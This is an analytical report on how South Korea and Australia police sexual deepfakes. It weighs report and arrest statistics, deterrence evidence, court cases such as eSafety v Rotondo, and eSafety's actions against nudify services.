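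| Period in 2024 | Days | Reports | Reports a day | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January to 27 August | 240 | 445 | 1.9 | Scandal breaks in the last days |
| 28 August to 25 September | 29 | 367 | 12.7 | Police crackdown starts on 28 August |
| 26 September to 14 October | 19 | 109 | 5.7 | Assembly passes the amendment on 26 September |
| 15 to 25 October | 11 | 43 | 3.9 | Law takes effect on 16 October |
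| 26 October to 28 November | 34 | 130 | 3.8 | |

The period in the last row is inferred. The Asia Business Daily's *4 out of 5 Suspects in 'Deepfake Sexual Crime' Are Teenagers* gives 649 cases for January to November, which can't be right if police already had 964 reports in October. The newspaper also gives an average of 6.98 reports a day since the crackdown began, which would produce 649 over 93 days. The 649 is therefore almost certainly the count from 28 August to 28 November.

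Reports peaked at 17.57 a day in the week of 7 to 13 September and fell to 2.86 a day in the week to 25 October. They had already dropped to an average of 5.7 a day in the 19 days before 15 October. About 80% of the fall therefore came before the new offences took effect, so the two weekly figures alone are weak evidence that the new law reduced reports.

The result of an interrupted time series here depends on which earlier trend to use:

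- If the baseline is January to August, reports doubled after the law, from 1.9 to 3.8 a day.
- If it is the part of the crackdown before the law, they fell by 61%, from 9.9 to 3.8.
- A straight line from the peak week through early October reaches zero on 17 October, so any report after that date would count as an increase.
- A curve fits better. Between the peak week and early October, reports were halving about every 15 or 16 days. At that pace the week to 25 October would have had about 2.7 reports a day, and it had 2.86.

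The last reading is the most plausible, because interest in a scandal tends to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. It would fully explain October's fall in reports without any effect from the law. Reports then settled at about twice the level before the scandal. In the year from November 2024, police recorded 1,553 cases, or 4.3 a day.

Several things could have pushed reports up in September and down by October. The scandal prompted people to report older offences, and those reports would fall once the backlog cleared. Other reports may have come from people who feared an image existed, though none was found. Unconfirmed lists of affected schools spread online in August, and the victim centre's largest category in 2025 was anxiety that an image might be circulating. In Gyeonggi Province, the response team took 133 reports between 26 August and 27 September 2024, whereas the provincial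 centre had supported 36 victims of such images in all of 2023.

ABC News' *South Korea fights deepfake porn with tougher punishment and regulation* also describes many girls and women taking their photos off Instagram, Facebook and other accounts. That gives offenders fewer photos to use, which would reduce the number of offences even if no one were deterred.

Police credited their arrests for the slowdown, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Police Arrest 506 Deepfake Sexual Crime Suspects and Detain 23 This Year*. Arrests did speed up, and news of classmates being caught could well have deterred other pupils. But the crackdown began when publicity was near its height, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the publicity.

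The amendment could still explain some of the fall. The Assembly's vote on 26 September was public, so offenders might have stopped before the law took effect. Police received about 11 reports a day in the first month of the crackdown, excluding the peak week, compared with 5.7 a day in the 19 days from the vote. Offenders anticipating the law could explain this timing, but fading publicity and an exhausted backlog could explain it equally well.

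A more basic reason to doubt that October's figures could show deterrence is that victims often discover these images weeks or months after someone makes them, and some never do. Even if every offender had stopped on 16 October, police would still have received reports of earlier offences for months. Sorting cases by offence date instead of report date would help, but the counts for recent months would always be too low until more victims discovered the images.

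Secret filming is a rough comparison group, because the amendment left its maximum sentence unchanged. If the change in penalties had worked quickly, synthesis cases at the victim centre should have risen less, or fallen more, than filming cases in 2025. Instead, their percentage change was about 25 points higher. The comparison doesn't support the law, but it is only weak evidence against it, because continuing victims distort it too and better tools probably pushed up synthesis cases alone.

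### How likely offenders are to be caught

Police ran a crackdown on all online sexual offences from 1 November 2024 to 31 October 2025, almost the whole first year of the amended law. Financial News' *Police Conduct Intensive Crackdown on Digital Sexual Violence* (2025) reports 4,413 cases, of which police solved 3,411. Two deepfake totals have been reported for this operation, 1,553 and 1,827.

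The smaller number includes only cases of making or handling false sexual images under the adult sex-crime law, which were 35.2% of the 4,413 reported cases. Some reports call it 35.2% of the crimes police "detected", which would give a different number. The larger number also includes 274 cases of child sexual exploitation material made with deepfake or similar technology.

The Korea Herald reported that police counted deepfakes of minors in both categories, but this seems inconsistent with the totals. The four categories of offence add up to exactly 4,413, and if the 1,553 included every deepfake of a minor, the broad total couldn't be higher than that. The 274 were more likely counted only among the 1,513 cases of child material. Moon describes the broad definition as wider still, covering child exploitation cases that involve AI-assisted deception or blackmail. In one case Moon reports,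 four teenagers falsely told victims that fake videos of them were circulating, and used the lie to make the victims record real ones.

Police solved 1,462 of the 1,827 cases (80%). They identified 1,438 suspects and detained 72 (5%). English reports usually describe all 1,438 as "arrested", but most were never in custody. Detention here means custody during an investigation, and it does not determine whether a suspect later goes to prison.

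The chance of being identified has probably increased. ZUM News' *police crack down on teen deepfake crimes* reports 267 suspects in 2024 before the August crackdown, and 963 during the crackdown up to March 2025. Police had received 445 reports in 2024 before the crackdown, so there were 60 suspects for every 100 reports. In the year from November 2024, there were 79 suspects for every 100 cases. The earlier rate is lower partly because police had not yet had time to solve the reports they received in July and August. Still, the clearance rate for all online sexual offences also rose, from 69.5% to 77.3%, while reported cases grew by 35%.

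These figures supply the chance of identification in the formula for expected punishment. The other terms need assumptions. Suppose victims report one offence in ten, a fifth of identified offenders go to prison, and the average term is 18 months, which is what the Seoul doctoral student received for his 1,141 images:

0.10 × 0.80 × 0.20 × 18 months = 0.29 months, or about 9 days

The 2024 amendment raised the maximum sentence for making a deepfake by 40%, from five years to seven. Lengthening every sentence by the same proportion would raise the expected punishment from 9 days to 12. Solving every reported case would instead raise it to 11 days, and doubling the number of victims who report would raise it to nearly 18. Police already solve 80% of reported cases, so most of the room for improvement is in reporting, whatever share of offenders the courts send to prison.

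The one-in-ten figure is a guess. Even at the 38.8% reporting rate in Umbach and colleagues' survey, which counted requests to websites as reports, an offender's chance of being identified would be 31%, not 80%.

The 80% is probably an overestimate. Cases that police find by going undercover may enter the statistics with a suspect already identified, and victims who think they know who did it are more likely to go to the police. Lee Eun-ui, a lawyer for victims of sexual crimes, told 김 and 안 that investigators rarely act on suspicion alone, so victims have to gather much of the evidence themselves. Some decide it isn't worth it, because even a successful case may bring a light sentence and little compensation.

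The victim centre's figures support this doubt. In 2025 it recorded 3,088 cases with an unidentified perpetrator, 21.1% more than a year earlier and equivalent to 29% of the people it helped. These cases cover every kind of digital sex crime, but the newspaper's report links the increase partly to AI-made images. A stranger who takes a photo from a public account is much harder for the victim to identify than a former boyfriend who filmed her.

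Some offenders also go undetected for years. The images that the Seoul traffic officer in Jung's report allegedly made could not affect the clearance rate until someone reported or found them.

The calculation in months of prison means little for teenagers, who made up 895 of the 1,438 suspects (about 62%), because most would go to a juvenile court. The Asia Business Daily's *Teenager Referred to Prosecutors for Producing and Distributing Deepfake Sexual Crime Content* describes a high-school student in South Chungcheong Province who allegedly made and shared deepfakes of three classmates in May 2026. Police analysed the student's phone and sent the case to prosecutors without detaining the student, and a school committee ordered the student to move to another school. These consequences followed from the student being identified and did not depend on the seven-year prison term in the statute.

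If the crackdowns deterred anyone, it was probably teenagers. Police identified 3.1 teenage suspects a day from 28 August 2024 to March 2025, and 2.5 a day from November 2024 to October 2025. Over the same periods, the number of suspects aged 20 or over rose slightly, from 1.4 a day to 1.5. Because the periods overlap by five months, the real change was larger than these averages suggest. Pupils may have stopped or become more careful. Police may also have worked through the school cases that came to light in August and then turned to adults who buy or keep the images, which the amendment had just made a crime.

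### Did offences fall in 2026?

In June 2026 police announced results from the first six months of their next crackdown, which began on 17 November 2025. They had solved 1,446 cases of online sexual crime and identified 1,506 suspects, 87 of whom they detained. The case and suspect totals were both about 15% below the half-year average of the previous crackdown. Police also said deepfake offences had fallen from the same period a year earlier. According to 장 (2026), in *사이버성폭력 사범 1506명 검거…절반이 10대*, they credited the stronger law and intensive policing, which they said had made people see deepfakes as a serious crime that would always be punished.

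The announcement gave no number for the fall, and the comparison period makes it hard to interpret. The earlier six months began in November 2024, soon after the scandal, when reports were still coming in at about twice their old rate, so some decline would be normal. Fewer reports could also mean that fewer victims came forward once the subject had left the news.

On 13 August, police said they had identified 419 people for deepfake crimes between January and July, and detained 17 (조, 2026, *경찰, '딥페이크 탐지' 기술 활용 419명 검거·17명 구속*). That is about 60 suspects a month, about half the 120 a month of the 2024-25 crackdown.

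The apparent halving would be the best evidence of a decline if the two numbers counted the same thing, but they may not. The headline and opening sentence attribute the 419 to software that detects deepfakes, while the next sentence presents them as all the deepfake suspects for the period. On the first reading, the number leaves out everyone police caught without the software. That could be many people, since a confession or the images on a phone are often enough evidence. The share detained, 4%, is too close to the earlier operation's 5% to help decide between the readings. The halving is therefore possible but unproven, and the June announcement is better evidence of a decline than the August number is of its size.

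Police effort also changed between the two crackdowns. NewsTomato's *경찰, 사이버성폭력 1506명 검거…피의자 70% 이상 10·20대* (2026) counts 377 undercover operations in the six months, which led to 181 of the 1,506 suspects, about one in eight. Officers could not use these methods in cases with adult victims until June 2025. More undercover work should produce more suspects for the same number of offences, so a fall despite the extra effort is somewhat stronger evidence of a real decline in offences, unless the operations took officers away from ordinary reports.

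By contrast, the KCSC's count rose, though both trends could be real. Police asked the KCSC to remove or block 36,135 illegal videos of all kinds in the year to October 2025. In the next six months they sent 37,687 such requests to the KCSC, the victim centre and other agencies, twice the earlier pace. If even a modest share of these concerned deepfakes, the extra police requests alone could explain much of the KCSC's increase. Reposts of old images and material from abroad would add to it.

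New offences by Korean schoolchildren could therefore fall while the KCSC finds more material online. The same pattern could appear if offenders moved to places where victims and police are less likely to find them, since police reports would fall while the regulator went on finding copies. The published totals can't distinguish this displacement from a real fall in offences. A repeat of the 2023 survey would distinguish them better if it included teenagers, who make up almost half of the victims in the centre's synthesis cases.

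### Evidence and images held abroad

All three counts depend on companies outside South Korea, whose cooperation affects who gets caught and what stays online. Foreign platforms answered 58% of data requests, or about 15,466 of 26,697, according to police figures that Jung reports from an Amnesty International forum in August 2026.

That does not mean police failed in 42% of cases, because one investigation can involve many requests, and police may not need any if the victim recognises a classmate's account. An answer also doesn't always identify anyone. The figure matters most when offenders don't know their victims, because the platform's records may be the only way to identify them. The 80% clearance rate probably combines a high rate for classmates and colleagues with a much lower one for strangers.

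Removal is harder still. The KCSC takes reports around the clock and first asks the site to delete the item. If the site does nothing, the case goes to a subcommittee on digital sex crimes, which can have Korean internet providers block access. Kim Byung-joon, who leads a KCSC team working to stop the spread of such material, told the forum that overseas sites rarely comply and that the regulator cannot in practice force them to. A block stops most people in South Korea from opening the page, but the image stays online for everyone else. So the 23,109 items for 2024 are requests, an unknown share of which led to deletion.

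The victim centre traced 26,658 sites while helping people get images deleted in 2025, and found 70.8% of them on servers in the United States, 5.7% in Australia and 5.6% in the Netherlands. These sites carried every kind of illegal sexual image, not only synthetic ones. A server's location reveals little about where the site's operator lives, so the figures indicate whose law could reach the hosting company.

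The concentration in one country may help here. Korean police plan to use the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal duty when they ask the hosts of sites under investigation to take images down. Before that duty began, 장 explains, such cooperation had mainly covered material showing children. The victim centre has also linked its deletion system to the reporting system of the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and works with Britain's Internet Watch Foundation on servers in countries such as the Netherlands and Russia. An adult whose image is on an uncooperative site has fewer such routes than a child does.

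South Korea could also join the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 treaty that 81 countries had ratified by November 2025, according to 백 and 박. Members agree to outlaw a common list of computer crimes, set up procedures for securing electronic evidence quickly, and help each other's investigators. The Council of Europe invited South Korea in 2023, but South Korea has not yet joined. Cho Seung-no, the Seoul police investigator, urged it to do so. Police also want dedicated liaison offices in the countries where the largest platforms are based.

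Membership would help most when a platform keeps the relevant records in a member country and will follow that country's law. It would help less with a service that holds little data or ignores courts. Joint police work can produce results without the treaty, at least for crimes that every country punishes. In March and April 2026, South Korea ran a month-long operation against child sexual exploitation material with seven Asian countries, including Singapore, and it led to 225 arrests. Such operations are harder for synthetic images of adults, because the countries involved don't all criminalise making or viewing them.

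## Australia: prosecuting and fining people who share images

Australian federal law covers fewer people than South Korea's because it applies to those who share synthetic sexual images of adults without consent, but not to those who only make or view them. Prosecutors can charge sharers with a criminal offence that Parliament rewrote in 2024. Separately, eSafety can order them to take an image down and ask a court to fine them. eSafety also acts against nudify services under other rules.

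### The 2024 offence

The previous offence worked badly for deepfakes because it covered only "private sexual material", in which the person shown could reasonably expect privacy. *Key Issues*, a chapter of the Australian Senate committee report on the 2024 bill, gives federal prosecutors' explanation of the problem. If someone put a woman's face on a publicly available pornographic video, the result usually fell outside the offence because the original picture of her face wasn't private.

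Australia's *Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Act 2024* made consent the test. Since 3 September 2024, anyone who uses a phone or internet service to transmit sexual material of an adult faces up to six years in prison if they know the person does not consent or are reckless about whether they do. Recklessness includes not considering whether the person consents. The offence covers both real and AI-made images, so prosecutors don't have to prove which kind an image is. Images of people who are, or appear to be, under 18 are covered by separate offences for child abuse material.

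The maximum sentence rises to seven years if the sender also created or altered the material. Creating an image therefore matters only if the same person shares it. The doctoral student jailed in Seoul would have committed no offence under this Act, because there was no evidence that he shared his deepfakes.

The main reason the federal offence covers sharing these images but not creating them is constitutional. The federal parliament can legislate only on certain subjects, one of which is telephone and similar services. An offence of sending something over the internet fits that power easily, but the Attorney-General's Department told the inquiry that offences of pure creation are usually left to the states. Two lawyers, Michael Bradley and Vinny Vijay, thought the power would also cover creation, because making AI images requires an internet service. That is true of a chatbot or a nudify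 service but not of a model that someone has already downloaded, so an offence built on this argument might miss people who use downloaded models.

Some states have made it an offence to create these images, not only to share them. South Australia passed a law in October 2024 against creating or distributing humiliating, degrading or invasive deepfakes, according to Stevens in *artificially generated content*. Victoria and New South Wales also criminalise producing such images. In Queensland, by contrast, the offence that police described to the inquiry in 2024 covered sharing and carried a maximum of three years in prison. The committee recommended that the states and the federal government agree on matching creation offences.

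### Objections to the bill

Jonathan Clough, a law professor, pointed out that the bill did not require prosecutors to prove that the person shown had not consented, only the sender's state of mind. Read literally, the bill could make a man guilty if he never thought about consent, even if the woman would have agreed to him sharing the picture. Clough and several victims' organisations also wanted the law to define consent, so that nobody could claim to have assumed it. Victoria already requires people to communicate consent actively.

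The Attorney-General's Department replied that consent has its ordinary meaning of a free and voluntary decision, which excludes agreement obtained by fear, force or deception. It did not want one offence to have its own definition while the Law Reform Commission was reviewing consent across the criminal law. Parliament left the wording unchanged. The lack of a definition is more likely to matter when a former partner shares a real picture than when someone shares a deepfake, because few people who put a stranger's face on a naked body can plausibly claim they thought she had agreed.

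The objection about young offenders matters more in practice. Children can be liable for federal offences from the age of ten, so a 14-year-old who shares a deepfake of a teacher can be charged with the same offence as an adult. For the youngest children, prosecutors must also prove that the child knew the act was seriously wrong in a criminal sense. The Law Council of Australia, which represents lawyers, wanted prosecutions of under-16s to require the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, as in Victoria and New South Wales, and wanted police to be able to issue cautions instead.

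The Australian Federal Police answered that they had never used the law then in force to charge anyone under 18 and would judge each case on its circumstances. Federal prosecutors added that a senior official must approve any case against a juvenile. The Act contains neither of the safeguards the Law Council proposed. The federal police record is only mildly reassuring, because the old offence did not cover most deepfakes and state police can also use the new one.

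The Law Council also objected to the penalties of six and seven years, because comparable state offences carried about three. The committee considered the penalties proportionate and expected them to deter people.

### The first prosecution

William Yeates was an 18-year-old law student in Adelaide when he began posting sexual deepfakes of a teenager he knew, within weeks of the Act taking effect. He used photos from her social media account, added degrading captions, and posted the results on X and a pornographic website. According to Mamamia's *'I was not yours to expose.'* (2026), she told the court that she first saw her school graduation photo on that site.

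Prosecutors brought 20 charges against Yeates. In April 2026 he pleaded guilty to four, and they withdrew the rest after negotiations, according to Shivaraman, a lawyer. Two of the four charges were for the seven-year offence of sharing material he had created or altered, and two were for using a phone or internet service to harass or offend. The Queenslander's *‘Degrading’: deepfake porn offender spared time in jail* (2026) lists a fifth, for making personal data available.

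On 27 October 2026 Judge Anne Barnett sentenced him to two years and three months in prison and suspended the whole term on a three-year good behaviour bond of $500. (All amounts in this section are in Australian dollars.) She also ordered him to pay the victim's medical expenses and give up his phone and laptop. She called the offending particularly serious because the images could reach a very large audience and stay online indefinitely. She weighed this against his youth, guilty plea, remorse, mental health diagnoses and lack of a record, and thought him unlikely to reoffend. International Business Times UK's *Australian Man Who Made Deepfake Porn of Teenage Girl Avoids Jail* (2026) reports that she found no malicious motive.

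Yeates's sentence was longer than the Seoul student's 18 months, but he will serve none of it if he keeps to the bond. The two cases are too different to show that Australian judges are more lenient. Similar mitigation also helped a man in New South Wales who sent women doctored nude pictures of themselves and demanded real ones. He won release from prison on appeal after a judge considered his mental health conditions (AAP's *abhorrent ai sextortionist wins bid to leave prison*).

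The case showed that police can identify a person who posts anonymously, but the first sentence came 20 months after the offending stopped. The prosecution may deter people more than the suspended term, since Yeates had to face his victim in open court and now has a conviction under his own name.

### The civil scheme

The Online Safety Act 2021 prohibits posting, or threatening to post, an intimate image without consent if either the poster or the person shown normally lives in Australia. The definition includes images that only appear to show someone, so deepfakes count. The 2024 offence doesn't cover threats, but prosecutors can use the harassment offence for threats made by phone or online.

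eSafety can give the poster a removal notice, which normally allows 24 hours to take all reasonable steps to get the image down. It can also give a remedial direction, which might require someone to delete their copies. If the person refuses, eSafety can ask the Federal Court for a civil penalty. It must prove its case on the balance of probabilities, meaning that its account is more likely than not to be true, whereas a criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt. The court still expects stronger evidence for graver allegations, and it can't impose a civil penalty on someone whom a criminal court has already convicted for substantially the same conduct.

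Julie Inman Grant, the eSafety Commissioner, told the Senate inquiry that the scheme exists to repair harm rather than to punish. Only one case had led to a civil penalty by September 2025.

### eSafety Commissioner v Rotondo

Anthony Rotondo, an Australian living in the Philippines, posted 12 deepfake videos of six people on a pornographic website between November 2022 and May 2023. According to the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *eSafety Commissioner v Rotondo (No 4)* (2025), six of the videos were online on 5 May 2023, when eSafety emailed him a removal notice and a remedial direction covering two of them. He replied that evening that he was not a resident of Australia and the notice meant nothing to him, adding, "Get an arrest warrant if you think you are right."

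Over the next three weeks he posted six more videos, some in retaliation against people involved in issuing the notice. He also ignored two infringement notices of about $3,300 each. eSafety could do little until October, when he flew to the Gold Coast on holiday. Nine days after he arrived, eSafety started court proceedings. When the court ordered him to remove the images and stop sharing them, he emailed the images to 50 addresses, including those of eSafety and media outlets, according to AAP's *man fined for contempt over intimate deepfake images*.

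On 27 October the court issued a warrant for contempt, and Queensland police arrested him the same day on other charges. A week later he gave eSafety his login details, and its investigators took the videos down. The court later fined him $25,000 for contempt.

The penalty case ended on 26 September 2025, after Rotondo had admitted 14 contraventions. Justice Longbottom set a separate amount for each.

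| Contravention | Maximum | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Five videos posted in November and December 2022 | $111,000 each | $15,000 each |
| One video posted in March 2023 | $137,500 | $18,500 |
| Six videos posted in May 2023, after the notice | $137,500 each | $35,000 each |
| Ignoring the removal notice for 175 days | $26.3 million | $20,000 |
| Ignoring the remedial direction for 175 days | $26.3 million | $20,000 |
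| Total | $54.2 million | $343,500 |

The maximums for ignoring eSafety are so high because the law treats each day as a new contravention. The judge treated each period of refusal as a single course of conduct and fined him about $114 a day. She could also have treated the 12 videos as a single course of conduct, since she accepted they were a connected series, but she wanted the penalty to reflect his defiance. She fined him about 13.5% of the maximum for each of the first six videos and about 25% for each of the later six.

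eSafety had asked for $400,000 to $450,000. The judge gave Rotondo credit for helping with the removal, which she accepted would probably never have happened without him. Rotondo said he had no money at all. He offered no evidence of this, but the judge accepted that he was not well-resourced and gave weight to a warning that eSafety's figure might be oppressive. That warning came from an amicus curiae, an independent lawyer whom the court had appointed because Rotondo had none. The Australian Federal Police Association had told the Senate inquiry that an offender with few assets is effectively impervious to civil proceedings, which may prove true here.

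Setting separate penalties may also expose a sender to a longer sentence. The 2024 Act raises the maximum to seven years for a sender who already has three or more civil penalty orders for this kind of conduct. Critics told the inquiry that hardly anyone would reach three, and Inman Grant knew of nobody who had offended more than three times. But if each of Rotondo's 12 penalties for posting counts as an order, he reached the threshold in one judgment.

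In a separate criminal case, a Queensland court sentenced him in September 2026 to two years in prison, which he had already served while awaiting trial. A jury had convicted him of 17 offences: 11 of stalking, five of distributing intimate images and one of distributing child exploitation material. Information Age's *Deepfake creator jailed over sexualised images* (2026) reports that the victims included Brisbane school students and people who had taken part in a fashion week. He remained in custody on other charges.

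### The evidence that penalties deter

Australian courts treat deterrence as the main purpose of a civil penalty, so they try to set an amount high enough to discourage both the offender and others. Justice Longbottom took this principle from earlier cases, most of them about companies and trade unions, so she did not need proof that fines reduce deepfake abuse.

eSafety nevertheless offered some evidence, in a report by Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University. McGlynn's opinion was that people may be deterred if they know such conduct is unlawful, can lead to sanctions and is likely to bring punishment. With that evidence before her, the judge accepted that the penalty must be large enough to send a message that such contraventions are serious. She rejected eSafety's suggestion that deterrence mattered more because this was the first case.

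In *Prof McGlynn’s Expert Testimony Key to Landmark Deepfake Abuse Case in Australia*, McGlynn (2025) later reported that the judge had found that civil penalties can act as a general deterrent. She wrote that her evidence drew on years of research and the testimony of women and girls. The judgment also mentions her part in a large study of legal responses to image-based abuse that used interviews and surveys in Britain, Australia and New Zealand.

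The evidence from victims is good evidence about harm, and the judge used it to find that deepfakes hurt victims much as real images do. It is weaker evidence about deterrence, because victims cannot know who decided not to make an image of them. Neither the judgment nor McGlynn's account cites a comparison of offending before and after a penalty. Nobody at the hearing was likely to question whether a penalty would deter others, because Rotondo represented himself and the amicus, who could not attend, had written that the penalty should have a high deterrent value.

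McGlynn's opinion fits Nagin's conclusion about certainty, but it depends on punishment being likely. Rotondo had little reason to expect punishment while he lived abroad. The removal notice told him he was breaking the law, and he responded with six more videos. He began to cooperate only after a week in custody.

### Complaints and removals

Formal action of this kind is very rare. eSafety (2026) released a table under freedom of information law that shows the number of complaints about intimate images and the actions it took in response.

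| Year to June | Complaints | Valid complaints that met the legal threshold | Informal notifications | Formal removal notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 4,589 | 3,641 | 3,478 | 2 |
| 2022–23 | 9,765 | 8,415 | 4,547 | 15 |
| 2023–24 | 7,570 | 5,785 | 863 | 4 |
| 2024–25 | 6,279 | 4,636 | 775 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 3,930 | 2,762 | 574 | 0 |

eSafety issued 22 formal removal notices over the whole period, fewer than one for every thousand complaints that met the threshold. Only two went to people who had posted images, and Rotondo received one of them. The rest went to online services and hosting companies. eSafety told the Senate inquiry that it rarely needs formal notices because informal requests succeed more than 80% of the time. That is a sensible way to get pictures down quickly, but it means that someone who posts an image has almost no chance of a civil penalty.

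Complaints fell by 17% in 2024–25, the year the new criminal offence took effect. They had already fallen by 22% the year before, so the drop is not evidence that the law worked. If complaints continued at the pace of late 2025, they would be about 25% higher in 2025–26 than in 2024–25.

The table does not show what share of complaints involves AI-made images. Much of the total has little to do with deepfakes. eSafety received 2,206 complaints of sexual extortion in the second half of 2025, equivalent to 56% of that period's image complaints. These cases often involve threats to publish real pictures that the victims had sent, so a change in the number of extortion complaints could hide a large change in complaints about AI-made images.

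The clearest AI-related trend is a rise in complaints involving children. In June 2025 eSafety announced that complaints about digitally altered intimate images of under-18s had doubled in 18 months. Four in five cases involved female victims, according to Sciberras in *Deepfake abuse of underage Australians doubles, sparking national warning from eSafety Chief*. As with the Korean counts, more reporting could explain part of the rise.

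Inman Grant had given the Senate inquiry a much more dramatic figure, saying that explicit deepfakes online had grown by as much as 550% "year on year" since 2019. At that rate, they would have multiplied more than ten-thousandfold in five years, so the figure makes more sense as growth over the whole period.

eSafety's removal rates also vary with how it describes them. It reported removing over 85% of image-based abuse material in 2024–25, and elsewhere claimed a success rate of up to 98%. The first can't mean that 85% of complaints ended in a removal, because eSafety made only 775 informal notifications that year for 4,636 complaints that met the threshold. Some notifications may have covered several complaints, but many complaints concerned images that nobody had yet posted. The 85% more plausibly describes the material that eSafety tried to remove. Neither percentage shows how long the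 images stayed online, and two of Rotondo's videos were up for almost a year before he handed over his password.

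## Australia: acting against the services that make the images

Removal notices and fines deal with one poster at a time, while a single nudify service can receive tens of thousands of visits a month from Australia. Since September 2025 eSafety has therefore also acted against the services. It began with rules meant to protect children. A law that Parliament passed on 25 November 2026 then gave it a power aimed at nudify services directly. (All amounts in this section are in Australian dollars.)

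### Two duties that already applied

Under the Online Safety Act 2021, industry associations write codes for each part of the internet, such as websites, app stores and search engines. If eSafety thinks a draft code gives people too little protection, it can write a binding standard instead. Codes and standards also cover foreign companies that serve Australians.

eSafety enforces the two slightly differently. A company that breaches a standard can face a formal warning or a court case straight away. A company that breaches a code first receives a direction to comply, and risks a penalty only if it ignores the direction. The maximum penalty is $49.5 million.

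Two duties matter for nudify services. Since December 2024, a standard has required AI services with a high risk of producing child sexual exploitation material to have safeguards against it. Since March 2026, the Age-Restricted Material Codes have required AI services that let people view or generate sexually explicit material to use age assurance to keep out under-18s, according to eSafety's *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia as regulatory pressure mounts*.

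### Withdrawals and returns

In September 2025 eSafety sent a formal warning to a UK-based company that ran some of the most popular nudify services in Australia. Two of its sites together had about 100,000 Australian visits a month. Its services had been used to produce child sexual exploitation material in schools, so eSafety relied on the first duty. The company withdrew three services from Australia late that year. They later returned under a new owner, with age checks and other safety measures.

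The second case began soon after the age codes took effect, when eSafety contacted an Argentina-based company and got no reply. In May 2026 it issued its first direction to comply under those codes, which gave the company 14 days to protect children. eSafety (2026) put the service's traffic at nearly 40,000 Australian visits a month in March, and its June announcement gave a figure of 50,000. The company withdrew the service and two associated ones. Australians can still open the landing pages, but the content is blurred and nobody can log in.

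A third company received a direction in early June and promised to comply within three weeks. By 26 June, eSafety had announced that the seven most-used nudify services in Australia had all withdrawn or taken steps to comply. The seven had received hundreds of thousands of visits a month before eSafety acted.

| eSafety's action | Services | Position in late June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Formal warning, September 2025 | Three, from a UK-based company | Back under a new owner, with age checks |
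| Direction to comply, May 2026 | Three, from an Argentina-based company | Offline in Australia until they have age checks |
| Direction to comply, early June 2026 | One | Had promised to comply |

None of the seven had clearly left for good. Three were open again, three had said they would stay away only until they could check users' ages, and the seventh had agreed to meet the rules.

The companies still gave in sooner than Anthony Rotondo, who responded to his removal notice by posting more videos. An Australian fine may be as hard to collect from a small company in Argentina as from an individual in the Philippines. But eSafety could also have ordered search engines, which do business in Australia and are subject to its courts, to stop listing the sites. A nudify service needs new customers to find it, so the threat of delisting may have mattered more than the possible $49.5 million fine.

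### Fewer images, or the same images made elsewhere?

The growth of the Argentina-based service is the best clue to displacement. When eSafety acted against it in May 2026, the regulator noted that the service's Australian traffic had risen sharply over the previous six months. The UK-based company's services had withdrawn in late 2025, about when the rise began, so some of their users may have switched to the Argentina-based one.

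The visit figures give a rough upper limit on how many users moved to the Argentina-based service. Even if all of its 40,000 monthly visits in March came from former users of the UK-based company's two sites, they would replace only 40% of the 100,000 visits those sites used to get. The true share must be lower, because the Argentina-based service already had some traffic before the rise. Users moving to this one service therefore can't have cancelled out the whole effect of the withdrawal.

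But the limit applies to only one service. Former users could also have gone to smaller sites, to Grok, or back to the original three services once they reopened. The rise may also have other causes, such as better tools or the publicity nudify services received that summer.

To tell whether people stopped using nudify services or switched to others, researchers would need monthly figures for Australian visits to all known services, including small ones, from well before September 2025. Figures from a comparison country would also help. If the total fell by about as much as the withdrawn services had lost, their users probably stopped, whereas a nearly unchanged total would mean they went elsewhere. eSafety's announcements give only visits to particular services at particular times. eSafety also keeps the services' names secret to avoid advertising them, which is sensible but prevents outside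 researchers from checking the totals.

Complaints don't settle the question either, because eSafety's published table doesn't separate out the ones that involve AI.

Visits are also an imperfect measure of harm, because one visitor may make no images and another may make hundreds. A withdrawal probably deters a curious pupil more easily than someone determined to humiliate a particular woman, so traffic could fall a good deal further than the number of images. Withdrawals could still do a lot of good in schools, where a single attempt can be enough to harm a classmate.

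### Whom an age check protects

A service that checks ages can reopen even if it keeps making sexual images of people without their consent, because the age codes control only who uses it. The child exploitation standard does control what a service makes, but only for child sexual exploitation material. Whether these rules prevent an image therefore depends on the ages of both the user and the person in the photo.

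| User | Person in the photo | Duty to prevent child sexual exploitation material | Duty to check ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil aged 15 | Classmate aged 15 | Applies | Applies |
| Pupil aged 15 | Adult teacher | Does not apply | Applies |
| Man aged 40 | Girl aged 15 | Applies | Does not stop him |
| Man aged 40 | Adult colleague | Does not apply | Does not stop him |

Neither duty covers the case in the last row. A man who passes the age check can upload a colleague's photo, and the service does not have to refuse to make a sexual image from it. He commits no federal offence unless he shares the image, and making it is a crime only in some states.

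The age checks give adults some protection. They make it harder for pupils to create sexual images of their teachers, and everyone is safer while a service is offline. Adults who want to stay anonymous may also be reluctant to prove their age, depending on the method. Checking an identity document could leave a record that police can use, whereas software that estimates age from a face doesn't need a name.

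Age checks could help a lot if most offenders are young. In South Korea's crackdown of 2024–25, most deepfake suspects were teenagers. Some may have been 18 or 19, old enough to pass an Australian age check, and teenagers may be overrepresented because classmates are probably easier to identify than strangers. The figures are still a good reason to expect age checks to help more with abuse in schools than anywhere else. Inman Grant, the eSafety Commissioner, was similarly cautious. She called age assurance "by no means a silver bullet" and said it would help to stop children from using these services.

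### App stores, search engines and model hosts

The codes also apply to the companies through which people find nudify services. In June 2026 eSafety was examining whether app stores and search engines were meeting their obligations over the nudify apps and websites available through them. Inman Grant also counted device manufacturers as gatekeepers, and wanted regulators to stop the services from making money. A few large gatekeepers serve almost everyone in the country, so an order to one search engine can affect more people than an order to one nudify website, whose users can easily switch to another.

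Hugging Face, another kind of gatekeeper, hosts AI models that other people upload, many of which anyone can download. After eSafety warned that Australians were misusing some of these models, the company changed its terms in late 2025. Uploaders must now take steps to prevent their models from being used to make child sexual exploitation material.

New terms achieve little if the host doesn't enforce them, and the downloadable models of real people that Hawkins and colleagues counted already broke their hosts' terms. Hugging Face's change matters more because a model host is expected to enforce its terms under the Australian standard, so eSafety has grounds to act if the company ignores a breach. But like the codes, the new terms cover only images of children, and they cannot affect a model that someone has already downloaded.

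### The ban the government promised

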